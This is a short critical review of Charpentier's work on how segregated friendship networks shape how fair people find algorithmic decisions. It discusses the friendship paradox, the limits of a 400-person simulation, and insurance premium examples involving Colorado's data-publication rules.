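Suppose Ana has three friends who each know only her. Her chance of a loan is 0.90 and each of theirs is 0.50. Ana compares herself with them and is satisfied. Her friends can compare themselves only with her, so all three feel unfairly treated, although they would see no difference if they compared themselves with one another. This is a version of the friendship paradox, in which well-connected people appear in many other people's comparisons. If well-connected people also tend to get better results, most people can end up comparing themselves with someone luckier.

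Charpentier's main claim is that segregated friendships can make two groups perceive different levels of fairness even when a decision rule satisfies statistical parity, and that this gap grows with segregation. The evidence for this claim is weaker than the evidence for the friendship paradox. Charpentier concedes that the main effect disappears when the two groups have exactly the same average outcome. The remaining effect depends on other differences, such as whether people with more contacts get better results.

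The simulation doesn't resolve the problem. Among its 400 invented people, split into two groups, perceived unfairness rises with segregation while the actual gap between the groups stays nearly constant. But the formula for outcomes gives one group an advantage from the start, because the group component, which has a weight of 0.7, averages about 0.67 in one group and 0.33 in the other. The result therefore shows how segregation might affect perceptions of an unequal system, not of one that satisfies parity. Charpentier calls for tests on data from real networks.

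The model also ignores how similar customers are to each other. It would count a reckless driver as unfairly treated for paying more than his friends, even if they are all careful drivers, whereas the Lipschitz condition would allow the difference. Real customers might also accept paying more, at least because of differences that they can see and consider relevant.

Even so, the model explains why complaints may not match actual overcharging. If Tom pays £900 when his expected claims are £400, but his friends pay £1,000, he may think he has a good deal. Maya, whose premium equals her expected claims of £400, may feel cheated if her friends pay £300. Charpentier suggests publishing comparative statistics so that people can look beyond their own contacts. Colorado's law lets the commissioner publish insurers' data in aggregated or anonymous form, which could show Tom what other drivers pay.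 He would also need to know which of those drivers have a similar risk to find out whether he is overcharged.
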